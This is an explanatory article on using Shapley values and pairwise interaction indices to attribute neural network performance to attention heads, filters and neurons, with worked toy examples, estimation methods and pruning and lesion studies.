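# Shapley values and interactions among attention heads and neurons in practice

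## How can a network's performance be shared out among its parts?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is taking part. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks apply the rule by treating a trained network as the team, its neurons or attention heads as the members, and its score on a task as the winnings. A pairwise interaction index, which comes from the same theory, is a number that measures how far two parts' joint effect on the score differs from the sum of their separate effects.

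The simplest way to measure a part's importance is to switch it off and see how far the score falls. If each part contributed independently, these drops would add up to the whole score, and Shapley values would be unnecessary. But often one part can take over another's work, or one part's output is useless until another processes it. The effect of switching off a part then depends on which others are running.

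### Units, ablation and coalitions

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function; the output is its activation. In image networks, many neurons share one set of weights, called a convolutional filter. The network slides this small grid of weights across the image to produce a map of where a local pattern, such as an edge, occurs.

Most language models are transformers, which handle text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to that list. An attention head moves information between tokens. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a head as reading from the residual stream of one token and writing to that of another, with which tokens it reads from determined separately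 from what it copies. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its output to the stream. Neurons also add to the stream. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes a neuron's contribution as an activation, which varies with the input, multiplied by a fixed list of numbers called the write vector.

The effects of heads and neurons on the score are generally not additive. Their outputs are summed in the residual stream, but later layers apply nonlinear functions to that sum.

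A unit is any part of the network that an analysis treats as one player, whether a neuron, a filter, a head or a group of heads. Ablating a unit means setting its output to zero or some uninformative value while the network runs, without retraining. In *Neuron Shapley*, a study of image classifiers, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) fixed a filter's output at its average over a set of validation images. This stops information from flowing through the filter but preserves the average signal to the next layer, which a zero would disturb. They did not retrain the other weights because even brief retraining for every combination of filters would have required far too much computation.

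The units that stay on form a coalition, S, and the value function, v, gives the network's performance, v(S), when only those units are running. Ghorbani and Zou treat this function as a black box that takes in a network and returns a number, such as its accuracy, its loss, or the gap in its accuracy between groups of people. With a set of units and a value function, a trained network meets the formal definition of a cooperative game, though the vocabulary is a metaphor. In Shapley's economics, v(S) was what a group could be sure of winning whatever its rivals did, whereas the units of a network have no rivals and no choices, and v(S) is just a measurement.

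An invented network with three attention heads, A, B and C, and made-up scores illustrates the definitions. With all three heads off, the score is 0. A or B alone gives 6, and the two together still give 6 because each is a backup for the other. C alone gives 0 because it can only build on what A or B supplies. Adding C to A, B or both raises the score to 10.

The leave-one-out effect of a head is the drop in score when only that head is switched off. Without A the network still scores 10, so A's effect is 0, and so is B's. Without C the score falls to 6, so C's effect is 4. The three effects sum to 4, although the network scores 10. A and B appear to do nothing, even though everything else depends on them.

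### The Shapley value

Suppose that all units start switched off and come on one at a time, in random order. As a unit comes on, the score changes by some amount. That amount is the unit's marginal contribution to the coalition already running. The Shapley value of the unit is the average of its marginal contributions over all possible orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, called it a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Three heads can come on in six orders:

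| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 3.67 | 3.67 | 2.67 |

The averages sum to 10, the score of the full network. C had the largest leave-one-out effect but has the smallest Shapley value.

With n units in a set N, the formula is

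$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The binomial coefficient in the denominator counts the coalitions of a given size, so the formula averages a unit's marginal contributions within each coalition size and then averages across sizes. Head A contributes 6 to the empty coalition. It contributes 0 to B alone and 10 to C alone, which averages 5, and it contributes 0 to B and C together. Its Shapley value is the mean of 6, 5 and 0, which is 3.67. The final 0 is A's leave-one-out effect, which has a weight of one third in the Shapley value here and 1/n in general.

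The case for this average rests on four properties. A unit that does not change any coalition's score gets a value of zero (the null player property). Two units that make the same difference to every coalition containing neither of them get equal values (symmetry). If the score is a sum of two scores, a unit's value is the sum of its values under each (additivity). The values of all units sum to the total (efficiency). The survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) restates Shapley's theorem that no other rule has all four properties.

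Ghorbani and Zou imagine a medical model running in several hospitals that are not allowed to share patient data. Because Shapley values are additive, each hospital can compute the neurons' values on its own cases, and the developers can then add up the results.

Rozemberczki and colleagues define a game so that the empty coalition scores zero, and efficiency then means that the Shapley values sum to v(N). When v measures a network's performance, v(∅) may be above zero, because a classifier with every unit off may still sometimes guess right. In that case, the Shapley values sum to v(N) − v(∅).

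Efficiency separates the Shapley value from its simpler competitors. Leave-one-out effects satisfy the other three properties, and so do the scores that each unit achieves alone. But in the example, the leave-one-out effects sum to 4 and the solo scores to 12. The Banzhaf value, an alternative from the study of voting power, gives every coalition equal weight, whereas the Shapley value gives every coalition size equal weight. The Banzhaf values for the three heads are 4, 4 and 3, a total of 11. Someone who wants to divide up the performance with nothing missing or counted twice has a reason to prefer Shapley's weights, but there is less reason to prefer them if the goal is only to rank units.

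Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation because the number of coalitions doubles with each added part. Three heads form eight coalitions. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model used in much of this research, has 144 attention heads and therefore about 2 × 10⁴³ coalitions, and Ghorbani and Zou worked with an image classifier of 17,216 filters. Every published Shapley value for networks this large is an estimate from a sample of coalitions.

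### Measures of interaction

The Harsanyi dividend, named after the economist John Harsanyi, is what a coalition adds beyond what its smaller subsets account for. The calculation starts with single components and works up to larger coalitions. A and B each score 6 alone, so each has a dividend of 6. Together they also score 6, but their individual dividends sum to 12, so the pair AB has a dividend of −6. C has a dividend of 0. The pair AC scores 10, while the dividends of A and C sum to 6, so the pair has a dividend of 4.

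| Heads on | Score | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 6 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 6 | −6 |
| A, C | 10 | 4 |
| B, C | 10 | 4 |
| A, B, C | 10 | −4 |

The −4 in the last row corrects a double count. C gains 4 by building on either A or B, but it still gains only 4, not 8, when both are running.

Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of a Set Function with Applications to Game Theory*, give the general formula, which adds and subtracts the scores of all subsets, together with its inverse:

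$$a(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T),\qquad v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}a(T)$$

The inverse recovers the score of every coalition from the full list of dividends. It also follows that the dividends of all non-empty coalitions sum to the full network's score minus the empty coalition's score. In the example, 6 + 6 + 0 − 6 + 4 + 4 − 4 = 10.

The Shapley value splits each coalition's dividend equally among its members. Head A's value is its own 6, plus half of −6 from AB, half of 4 from AC and a third of −4 from ABC, which gives 3.67 as before.

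A dividend describes one coalition on its own. To describe how two units i and j work together in general, one needs their joint effect in the company of other units T:

$$\delta_{ij}(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)$$

Grabisch and colleagues interpret this as the marginal contribution of j when i is present minus its marginal contribution when i is absent. The result is positive when the two are synergistic, adding more together than they do separately, and negative when they are redundant. For A and B it is −6 if C is off and −10 if C is on. It is more negative with C on because C raises the worth of whatever A and B supply, so each preserves more performance when the other is off.

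Any single score for the pair has to settle how much each of these situations should count. The dividend of the pair takes only the case in which everything else is off. The Shapley interaction index takes an average that gives equal weight to every size of the surrounding coalition:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\;\delta_{ij}(T)$$

For A and B, this is the plain mean of −6 and −10, which is −8. Grabisch and colleagues credit the index for pairs to Murofushi and Soneda. Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, later derived it for groups of any size from properties like those of the Shapley value. One of those properties is that the index equals the Shapley value of i in a game where j is always on, minus the Shapley value of i in a game where j is always off. A is worth 0 when B is always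 on and 8, the mean of 6 and 10, when B is always off, so the difference is again −8.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, proposed a different average. Units again come on in random order, and the joint effect of i and j counts at the moment before either has arrived. For order two, which covers single units and pairs, a pair's score is

$$J_{ij}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{\delta_{ij}(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}$$

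and a single unit's score is simply what it achieves alone, v({i}) − v(∅). Head C comes before both A and B in a third of all orders, so the pair scores two thirds of −6 plus one third of −10, or −7.33.

| Pair | Dividend | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor index, order two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −6 | −8 | −7.33 |
| A, C | 4 | 2 | 2.67 |
| B, C | 4 | 2 | 2.67 |

The Shapley-Taylor solo scores of 6, 6 and 0 and the three pair scores sum to the total of 10. With the Shapley interaction index, the scores of single units are their Shapley values, which already sum to 10, and adding the pair scores lowers the sum to 6. *Faith-Shap* (2022), which sets out the axioms behind several of these indices, confirms that the Shapley interaction index loses efficiency once it scores more than single units. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this a serious fault, arguing that it makes the index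 exaggerate interactions or give them signs that look wrong.

The Shapley-Taylor index of order two also has a drawback, which is that it gives C an individual score of 0 and assigns all of C's importance to pairs that include C. The Shapley value instead gives each unit a score that reflects how the unit behaves alongside others.

The difference in weights is substantial in a large network. With 144 heads, for example, each pair has 142 others around it. The Shapley interaction index gives each size of surrounding coalition, from 0 to 142, a weight of 1/143. The Shapley-Taylor index gives the empty coalition about twice that weight and the coalition of all 142 only 1/72 of it. Roughly three quarters of its weight falls on networks with fewer than half of the other heads running. A dividend for a pair describes the two heads with all the others removed. Of the three, the Shapley interaction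 index comes closest to describing the network as people use it, though almost all of its average comes from versions with some heads removed.

The same indices can be computed with a network's inputs as the players. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025) measured interactions between the words of a text and found that language models combine the words of an idiom nonlinearly, as one would hope, since an idiom's meaning is not the sum of its words. An earlier version of that work, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), used a simpler score, the length of a vector of joint effects divided by the length of the model's output vector. Because lengths are never negative, such a score can show that two things interact but cannot distinguish synergy from redundancy, which is the main point of studying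 cooperation between heads.

A pair's interaction index can also differ in sign from the Shapley values of its units. A unit that interferes lowers performance, so its Shapley value is negative. A and B have a strongly negative interaction index, but each is useful and has a positive Shapley value. A head that lowered the performance of every coalition it joined by 2 points would have a Shapley value of −2 and an interaction index of zero with every other head.

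### Backups and the leave-one-out test

Economists knew the problem with leave-one-out effects long before anyone applied them to networks. In one of Shapley's examples, traders each own a single glove, and a matching pair sells for a dollar while an odd glove is worthless. If there are two right gloves and one left glove, losing one right glove costs the group nothing, so the price of right gloves under pure competition would be zero. Under the Shapley value, each owner of a right glove gets 17 cents and the owner of the left glove gets 67. The owners of right gloves get credit for the orders of joining the group in which their glove completes a pair.

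A well-documented case inside a language model has the same structure. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Earlier work had identified three attention heads that help write the right name, Mary, into the output. The score is the margin by which the model favours Mary over John, measured in logits, the raw values a model gives to possible next words. Ablating all three heads lowers the average margin by only about 11 per cent, from 2.57 to 2.29. Once the three are gone, eight other heads, which earlier researchers had labelled as backups, roughly triple their direct contribution to the margin, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the three together with the eight does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

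Gong and colleagues also tested how well various measurements distinguish the eight backups from the other heads. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. The leave-one-out effect scored 0.603, and their own method scored 0.941. Their method measures the effect of ablating a head after the three main heads have been removed, then subtracts the effect of ablating it in the intact model. In the three-head example, the corresponding comparison is between B's effect of 10 with A removed and its effect of 0 with A present.

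They also prove, more generally, that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head can be indistinguishable by any measurement that takes one unit at a time in the intact network, whether it uses activations, derivatives or single ablations. For example, if we add a fourth head, D, that never affects any coalition, A and D both have a leave-one-out effect of 0. But A's Shapley value is 3.67 and D's is 0, because the Shapley formula also includes networks in which B is off. The method of Gong and colleagues takes far less computation than a full set of Shapley values, but someone has to specify which heads to remove first. For GPT-2 small, that list came from years of earlier work.

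Studies can report the same interaction with opposite signs, depending on how they count. Gong and colleagues start from the intact network and count damage as positive. Removing A or B alone does no damage, but removing both does 10 points of damage, so their interaction is +10. If the interaction is calculated from the scores of coalitions instead, the same four numbers give −10, which also indicates redundancy.

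The coalition scores also do not show how the backup works. The example could be explained by self-repair, in which later units change their output to make up for an ablated one, or by duplication, in which A and B always write the same information and one copy is enough. Ahmad and colleagues argue for a third mechanism. In four language models that had to judge statements true or false, they gradually weakened an upstream signal and measured what other units, mostly later in the network, contributed to the verdict. In 68 of the 81 units within reach of the signal, the contribution changed in proportion to the signal, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights, which push against the signal. A counterweight already opposes the signal in the intact model, and its opposition shrinks as the signal weakens. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B-it lowered the margin for the right verdict by 2.1 in normal operation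 and raised it by 3.9 after the experimenters had reversed the signal well beyond its natural range. A unit like this has both positive and negative marginal contributions, and an average over coalitions mixes them.

### Different networks with the same values

This mixing is a general feature of the Shapley value, which gives each unit a single number that does not show the interactions separately. People often recommend the value because it takes interactions into account, and Ghorbani and Zou are right to do so, since the formula uses every coalition and every dividend enters into the result. A's 3.67 combines 6 for its own work, −3 for its redundancy with B, +2 for its synergy with C and −1.33 from the three heads together, but these four terms cannot be recovered from the total.

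A second invented network makes the loss plain. Let its three heads work entirely independently, with A always adding 3.67, B always adding 3.67 and C always adding 2.67. Its Shapley values are the same as those of the first network, and all its interactions are zero. Yet the two respond quite differently to ablation:

| Heads ablated | Score with backups | Score with independent heads |
|---|---|---|
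| none | 10 | 10 |
| A | 10 | 6.33 |
| C | 6 | 7.33 |
| A and B | 0 | 2.67 |
| A and C | 6 | 3.67 |

Shapley values would be a poor guide for an engineer who wanted to prune the first network by permanently removing heads without retraining. Head C has the lowest Shapley value, but removing it lowers performance by 4 points, while removing A has no effect. Leave-one-out results show that removing B alone is also harmless, yet removing both A and B would eliminate all of the network's performance. The pair score for A and B, which is negative under all three measures, indicates this risk, while the Shapley values and leave-one-out effects do not.

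## How are the values estimated in large networks?

Exact Shapley values for n units require 2ⁿ runs of the network on the test data, one for each coalition. For 14 units that means 16,384 runs, which is practical, but for larger networks researchers have to sample coalitions. Which coalitions they choose affects how much computation is needed and can also change what the estimate measures.

### Sampling random orders

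The standard method uses Monte Carlo estimation, averaging each unit's marginal contributions over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. Rozemberczki and colleagues credit Castro and others (2009) with its use for cooperative games in general.

In the example with heads A, B and C, suppose a program draws only the orders A, B, C and C, A, B. The estimates are then 8, 0 and 2, far from the true values of 3.67, 3.67 and 2.67. They still sum to the full score of 10 because the contributions within each complete order do. The estimates are also unbiased, meaning they are right on average over many repetitions. But the random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders. In a network with 17,216 filters, even one complete order takes 17,216 evaluations.

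### Dead networks and settled filters

Ghorbani and Zou made this feasible for image networks with two shortcuts. For each random order, their program starts with the full network and ablates one filter after another. The drop in the score at each step is that filter's marginal contribution to the filters that remain. In the shortcut called truncation, the program stops evaluating once the score falls below a set threshold and records a contribution of zero for every filter it has not yet reached.

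Networks stop working early when filters are removed at random. Inception-v3, an image classifier, fails after losing about 10 per cent of its filters, and SqueezeNet, a smaller network that Ghorbani and Zou trained to detect gender from photographs of faces, fails after losing about a fifth. Truncation, which stops removing filters once accuracy falls below a threshold, therefore saves roughly nine tenths of the work on Inception-v3. The threshold for SqueezeNet was 60 per cent accuracy, which a classifier can reach on those photographs by always guessing the more common gender. For Inception-v3, which had 74 per cent accuracy when intact, one appendix gives a threshold of 20 per cent and another gives 10. Truncation leaves out any contributions below the threshold, so the values from one removal order sum to the full score minus the score at which the program stopped.

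A given filter in Inception-v3 is among the first tenth removed in only one order out of ten. By these figures, in the other nine the network has already stopped working when the filter is removed, so the filter contributes about zero. Its Shapley value is therefore roughly a tenth of its average effect in networks with at least 90 per cent of the filters running.

The other shortcut comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which of many slot machines with unknown payouts are worth another try. Ghorbani and Zou mainly wanted to identify the 100 most valuable filters, so they could stop measuring a filter once it was clearly in or out of the top 100. After each round, their program computes a confidence interval for every filter, a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. It then keeps sampling only the filters whose intervals extend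 more than 0.0001 both above and below the hundredth-largest estimated value, and it stops when none are left.

Plain sampling used about 100,000 samples for each of SqueezeNet's 2,976 filters. The bandit method used fewer than 10,000 for most filters and, on average, 8.7 per cent as many as plain sampling. Filters ranked near 100th needed the most samples. The two sets of values agreed closely, with an R² of 0.975 and a rank correlation of 0.988. Exact values can't be computed for this many filters, so the comparison is only between two sampling methods.

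The run on Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each, or about 25,000 core-hours. Ghorbani and Zou estimated that it required 4.5 × 10⁷ forward passes (runs of the network), each on a batch of 128 images. But they based that estimate on 3,000 orders with fewer than 1,500 removals in most of them, and 3,000 × 1,500 is only 4.5 × 10⁶. Neuron conductance, an alternative method that uses derivatives instead of ablation, took 19 hours on the same cluster.

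### Stopping at half the heads

In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) adapted the algorithm to the 144 attention heads of XLM-R Base, a multilingual language model. Their value function was accuracy on 512 examples in one language, and they ablated a head by multiplying its output by zero. They were looking for heads that lower accuracy, so they compared each confidence interval with zero instead of with the k-th largest value. They stopped sampling a head once its whole interval lay above zero, because they could then be confident that it was not harmful. A harmful head should rarely meet that criterion, so the program keeps sampling it. The published version (Held and Yang, 2023) stops sampling a head as soon as its interval excludes zero on either side. Under this rule, sampling may never stop for a head whose true value is exactly zero.

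Held and Yang also changed the truncation. They end each random order when fewer than half of the heads remain, whatever the score, so researchers do not need to pick a threshold for every dataset. Ghorbani and Zou skip networks that no longer work, where the missing contributions are close to zero, but a transformer with half its heads may still work well. Held and Yang cite earlier research that removed up to 40 per cent of a model's heads without affecting its accuracy on an English reasoning task. They acknowledge that their cutoff biases the estimates towards a head's effect when most of the network is present.

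In the three-head example, if we leave out only the cases in which a head joins an empty network, the averages for A and B both become 2.5 and C's becomes 4. C had the lowest Shapley value but now ranks first, and the averages sum to 9 instead of 10.

In a larger network, the sum of the estimates can be further from the sum of the true Shapley values. Suppose that accuracy is 84 per cent with all heads on, 40 per cent with a random half of them and 33 per cent with none. The Shapley values would sum to 84 − 33, or 51 points. Averaging each head's contributions over only the networks with at least half of the heads gives estimates that sum to 2 × (84 − 40), or 88 points. If the program enters zeros for the heads it does not reach, as Ghorbani and Zou's does, the sum is 44. Entering zeros changes the scale of the estimates but not their signs, and Held and Yang's pruning relies on the signs.

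So these estimates are not strictly Shapley values. They belong to a wider family, for which Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, give the general formula:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}p_{|S|}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The weights p depend only on coalition size. Only the Shapley weights guarantee efficiency, meaning that the values sum to the model's total performance. Held and Yang's cutoff sets the weights to zero for coalitions of fewer than 72 heads and, if no zeros are entered for the smaller coalitions, doubles the Shapley weights for the rest. Held and Yang criticise an earlier gradient-based score because it lacks efficiency, but with the cutoff their own estimates lack it too.

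This is a fault if the aim is to divide up the model's performance. It matters less for pruning a few heads, because the pruned network keeps most of its heads. Held and Yang removed heads in order of estimated value and measured accuracy as the network shrank. The truncated bandit estimates beat plain Monte Carlo estimates by 1.6 points on average, and by 15.1 points when 44 per cent of the model's capacity remained. The two methods differ in both truncation and sampling efficiency, so it is unclear which produced the gain.

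Another common design switches each head on or off with a coin toss. Such uniform random masks keep about half of the heads, and they estimate Banzhaf values instead of Shapley values. With 144 heads, the methods visit very different networks:

| Method | Other heads running | Share of samples with at least 108 others running |
|---|---|---|
| Complete random orders | 0 to 143, equally often | 25% |
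| Random orders stopped at half | 72 to 143, equally often | 50% |
| Uniform random masks | usually 60 to 83 | less than one in a billion |
| Leave-one-out | always 143 | 100% |

With uniform masks, researchers measure how a head behaves when about half of the model is masked, and they almost never test a model close to the one people use.

### How many samples does a harmful head need?

Held and Yang take their confidence intervals from the empirical Bernstein bound, which limits how far the average of t samples, μ̂, is likely to be from the true mean, μ:

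$$|\hat\mu-\mu|\le\sigma_t\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(3/\delta)}{t}}+\frac{3R\ln(3/\delta)}{t}$$

Here σₜ is the standard deviation of the samples, R is the width of the range they could span, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The first term accounts for noise in the samples, and the second accounts for rare, large effects not yet sampled.

Held and Yang set R to 1 and δ to 0.1. Since ln 30 is about 3.40, the second term is 10.2/t. Suppose a head lowers accuracy by 0.01 on average, which is about five of the 512 examples. The program can classify it as harmful only if the margin of error is below 0.01. That takes more than 1,020 samples even if all the samples are identical, which makes the first term zero. It takes about 1,200 samples if the standard deviation is 0.02, and about 1,530 if it is 0.05. For a head that lowers accuracy by only one example out of 512, it takes more than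 5,200. Each random order reaches only half of the heads, so 1,020 samples of one head require about 2,040 orders.

The minimum number of samples is high mainly because R is set to 1, which allows for a single head changing accuracy by 100 percentage points. If the researchers knew that a head's effects spanned a range of at most 0.1, the minimum would fall from 1,020 samples to 102. But a head can raise accuracy as well as lower it, so the strict worst case is R = 2, which would double the minimum.

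Ghorbani and Zou also use R = 1, in a slightly different version of the bound, and conclude that its margins are pessimistic. Their SqueezeNet comparison supports this. At the error rate they chose for it, the second term is about 8.6/(t − 1), so reaching a margin of 0.0001 takes about 86,000 samples even without any noise. That probably explains most of the 100,000 samples that plain sampling needed. The bandit's tenfold saving is real, but it is measured against a very demanding guarantee. Plain sampling might have given similar values if it had been stopped much earlier.

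The more recent *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang, 2026) uses truncation and a top-k bandit to decide which convolutional filters to freeze before a network learns its next task. Its interval drops the second term and is just a multiple of σ/√t, from the normal distribution. At 95 per cent confidence, detecting an effect of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02 would take 16 samples instead of 1,200. But if a filter's first few samples are all identical, its interval has zero width, and the program may discard it at once. This is a realistic risk for a filter that matters only in a few coalitions.

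The Bernstein bound also applies to one head at a time. If δ = 0.1 meant a 5 per cent chance of error on each side, about seven of 144 harmless heads could be labelled harmful. The bound is loose, so the true number is much smaller. Held and Yang found the same set of negative heads in three separate runs, which shows that sampling noise had little effect on which heads were labelled negative. The runs did not test the effect of the cutoff at half the heads, because all three used the same cutoff.

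Held and Yang report that estimating the Shapley values took about 3.27 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, roughly 98 times the 3.33 × 10¹⁴ needed for a gradient-based method. The Shapley estimates took several days on a single graphics card. To save time, they recommend first using gradients to find the heads that the output is sensitive to, then using Shapley values to learn whether each one helps or harms. They accept that this may miss some harmful heads.

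### Faster estimators

Sampling random orders wastes information, because each measured score counts only towards the units switched immediately before and after it. Another method uses every score for every unit, adding it if the unit is in the coalition and subtracting it otherwise, with suitable weights. This adds noise, because the error depends on the size of the scores rather than on the small differences between neighbouring coalitions.

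Witter and colleagues reduce that noise by first fitting a simple model, f, to the sampled scores. The model can be a linear function or a set of decision trees, for which exact Shapley values are easy to compute. By additivity,

$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(f)+\phi_i(v-f)$$

so it remains only to estimate the values of the residual, v − f, which is small if the model fits well. In their tests the error was up to 11 times lower than with random orders. It was up to 6.5 times lower than with Kernel SHAP, a popular method that fits a weighted linear function to the scores and reads the Shapley values from its coefficients. The tree version does worse than Kernel SHAP when samples are few. With enough samples it approaches the true values even if the trees fit badly, a guarantee that ProxySPEX, a related tree-based method, does not have.

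Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions, which uniform masks miss. With 144 heads, the total weight of all coalitions of size 143 is about 36 times that of all coalitions of size 72.

Many estimators also work better when they measure each coalition together with its complement, the set of all units that the coalition leaves out. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why. They prove that the Shapley value depends only on the differences between the scores of complementary coalitions. For head A in the three-head example, the sum is

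$$\phi_A=\frac{6-10}{3}+\frac{6-0}{6}+\frac{10-6}{6}+\frac{10-0}{3}=3.67$$

where the four differences compare A with BC, AB with C, AC with B, and ABC with the empty network. Anything that raises a coalition and its complement equally has no effect on the values, so an estimator need not model it.

OddSHAP fits only the part of the score that affects the Shapley values. With about 100 evaluations per player, it had the best average rank among 11 estimators in games of 14 to 101 players. In the largest game, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 2.7 for sampling random orders. At the same rate, 144 heads would take about 14,400 evaluations. *ShapleyOG* (2026) applies the same idea using Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth functions. In its tests on a 111-player game with 4,096 evaluations, the errors of the competing estimators differed more than a thousandfold.

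These benchmarks attribute predictions to input features, such as the columns of a table, so the gains may not carry over to heads and filters. In an image network, if a coalition works, its complement almost always fails, so measuring the complement adds little. Pairing also conflicts with Held and Yang's cutoff, because the complement of a coalition with more than half of the heads has fewer than half and is excluded. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows more generally that, for two broad classes of estimator, the leading part of the error depends on how the coalitions are sampled and on the simple model used to approximate the scores.

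Some methods for language models reduce computation by ignoring most interactions. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) treats whole layers as players and, for each one, considers only the influence of adjacent layers. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) gives each head its own dividend plus half of the dividend for each pair it belongs to, and drops all larger groups. In the three-head example this gives 5, 5 and 4, which sum to 14 instead of 10 because the trio's dividend of −4 is missing. The paper's value function is the entropy of the heads' attention patterns, a measure of how varied they are, so the resulting values do not measure task performance.

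Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, keep more of the interactions by training a substitute for the language model. They ran Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, with 8,000 different sets of layers removed and measured how well each version predicted text. They then trained a tiny neural network to predict that score from the list of remaining layers. This network scored 80,000 more combinations with very little computation, and they used these scores to estimate each layer's contribution.

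All the training examples kept between 18 and 30 layers. The predictions were accurate on new combinations of the same sizes, with an R² of about 0.94, but R² fell to 0.25 when three of the five sizes in the test were 16, 14 and 12 layers. Ding and colleagues consider this drop expected and match the training sizes to the amount of pruning they plan. That is sensible for pruning, but the resulting values, like Held and Yang's, describe layers only in networks that are more than half complete. Estimating true Shapley values this way would also require accurate predictions for networks with fewer layers, where the substitute is least reliable.

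## What did Shapley values find among neurons?

Neuroscientists used Shapley values to score neurons well before researchers applied them to large image networks. Neuroscientists have traditionally inferred what a brain area does from what goes wrong when it is damaged. Most of these lesion studies consider one damaged area at a time, so they are leave-one-out tests and can miss an area's role if other areas can take over for it. To develop a better method, some researchers used artificial networks small enough that they could test every combination of switched-off neurons.

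### Lesions in small evolved networks

An early attempt did without Shapley values. Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What?* (2000), gave each neuron a contribution score, c. To predict how well a damaged network would perform, they added up the scores of the neurons still running, S, and passed the sum through a curve, f:

$$\text{predicted performance}=f\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}c_i\Bigr)$$

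Their program fitted the scores and the curve together, requiring that f never fall as the sum rises. They tested it on a ten-neuron network designed to mislead simpler methods. Switching off one neuron at a time did not reveal the importance of three neurons with overlapping roles. Correlating activity with performance gave a high score to a neuron that had no effect. The fitted scores avoided both errors, although the program used only 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations. Its predictions for 230 test combinations correlated at 0.998 with the true results.

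The program did nearly as well on three networks evolved through simulated selection to steer agents in search of food. But a curve applied to a sum can't represent every kind of interaction, including the one in the example with heads A, B and C. There, C scores less than B when each is alone but more than B when each is paired with A, so C would need a c both lower and higher than B's.

Shapley values do not have this problem, because they exist for any set of coalition scores. Keinan and colleagues introduced them to lesion research as multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004). They demonstrated the method on a model of a nervous system and on data from experiments that temporarily deactivated parts of a brain. The group's *Causal localization of neural function*, from the same year, also used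 artificial and biological data.

From the beginning, the method included a way to score pairs, which *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (2005) sets out formally. Two neurons, i and j, become a single compound unit that is either on or off. The interaction is the Shapley value of this compound, minus the value of i in a network that lacks j, minus the value of j in a network that lacks i:

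$$I_{ij}=\phi_{(ij)}-\phi_{i\mid j\text{ off}}-\phi_{j\mid i\text{ off}}$$

In the three-head example, the compound of A and B adds 6 when C is off and 10 when C is on, so its value is 8. A is also worth 8 without B, and B is worth 8 without A. The interaction is 8 − 8 − 8, or −8, which equals the Shapley interaction index. The two definitions always agree, so researchers can get the index from three ordinary Shapley calculations.

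Much of the early work relied on single-neuron values, however. Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin, in *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents* (2006), evolved ten-neuron networks for agents that had to stand still on food for an exact number of steps before eating it. They wanted to know how widely the work of counting was spread across the neurons. To ablate a neuron, they randomised when it fired but preserved its average firing rate. Ten neurons form only 1,024 coalitions, so they could calculate the Shapley values without sampling coalitions. They then summarised the values, c, in an index of distribution:

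$$D=1-\frac{\sigma(c)}{\sqrt{(n-1)/n^2}}$$

Here n is the number of neurons and σ(c) is the standard deviation of their values after scaling the values to sum to 1. D is 0 if one neuron has all the value and 1 if all neurons have equal value. D rose as the required wait grew from one step to six, and agents with longer waits were harder to evolve. The correlation between D and average evolutionary success was −0.8 for spiking neurons, which accumulate input over time, and −0.9 for a simpler type. Each correlation was based on only six waiting periods, and only a few successful agents had evolved for the longest waits.

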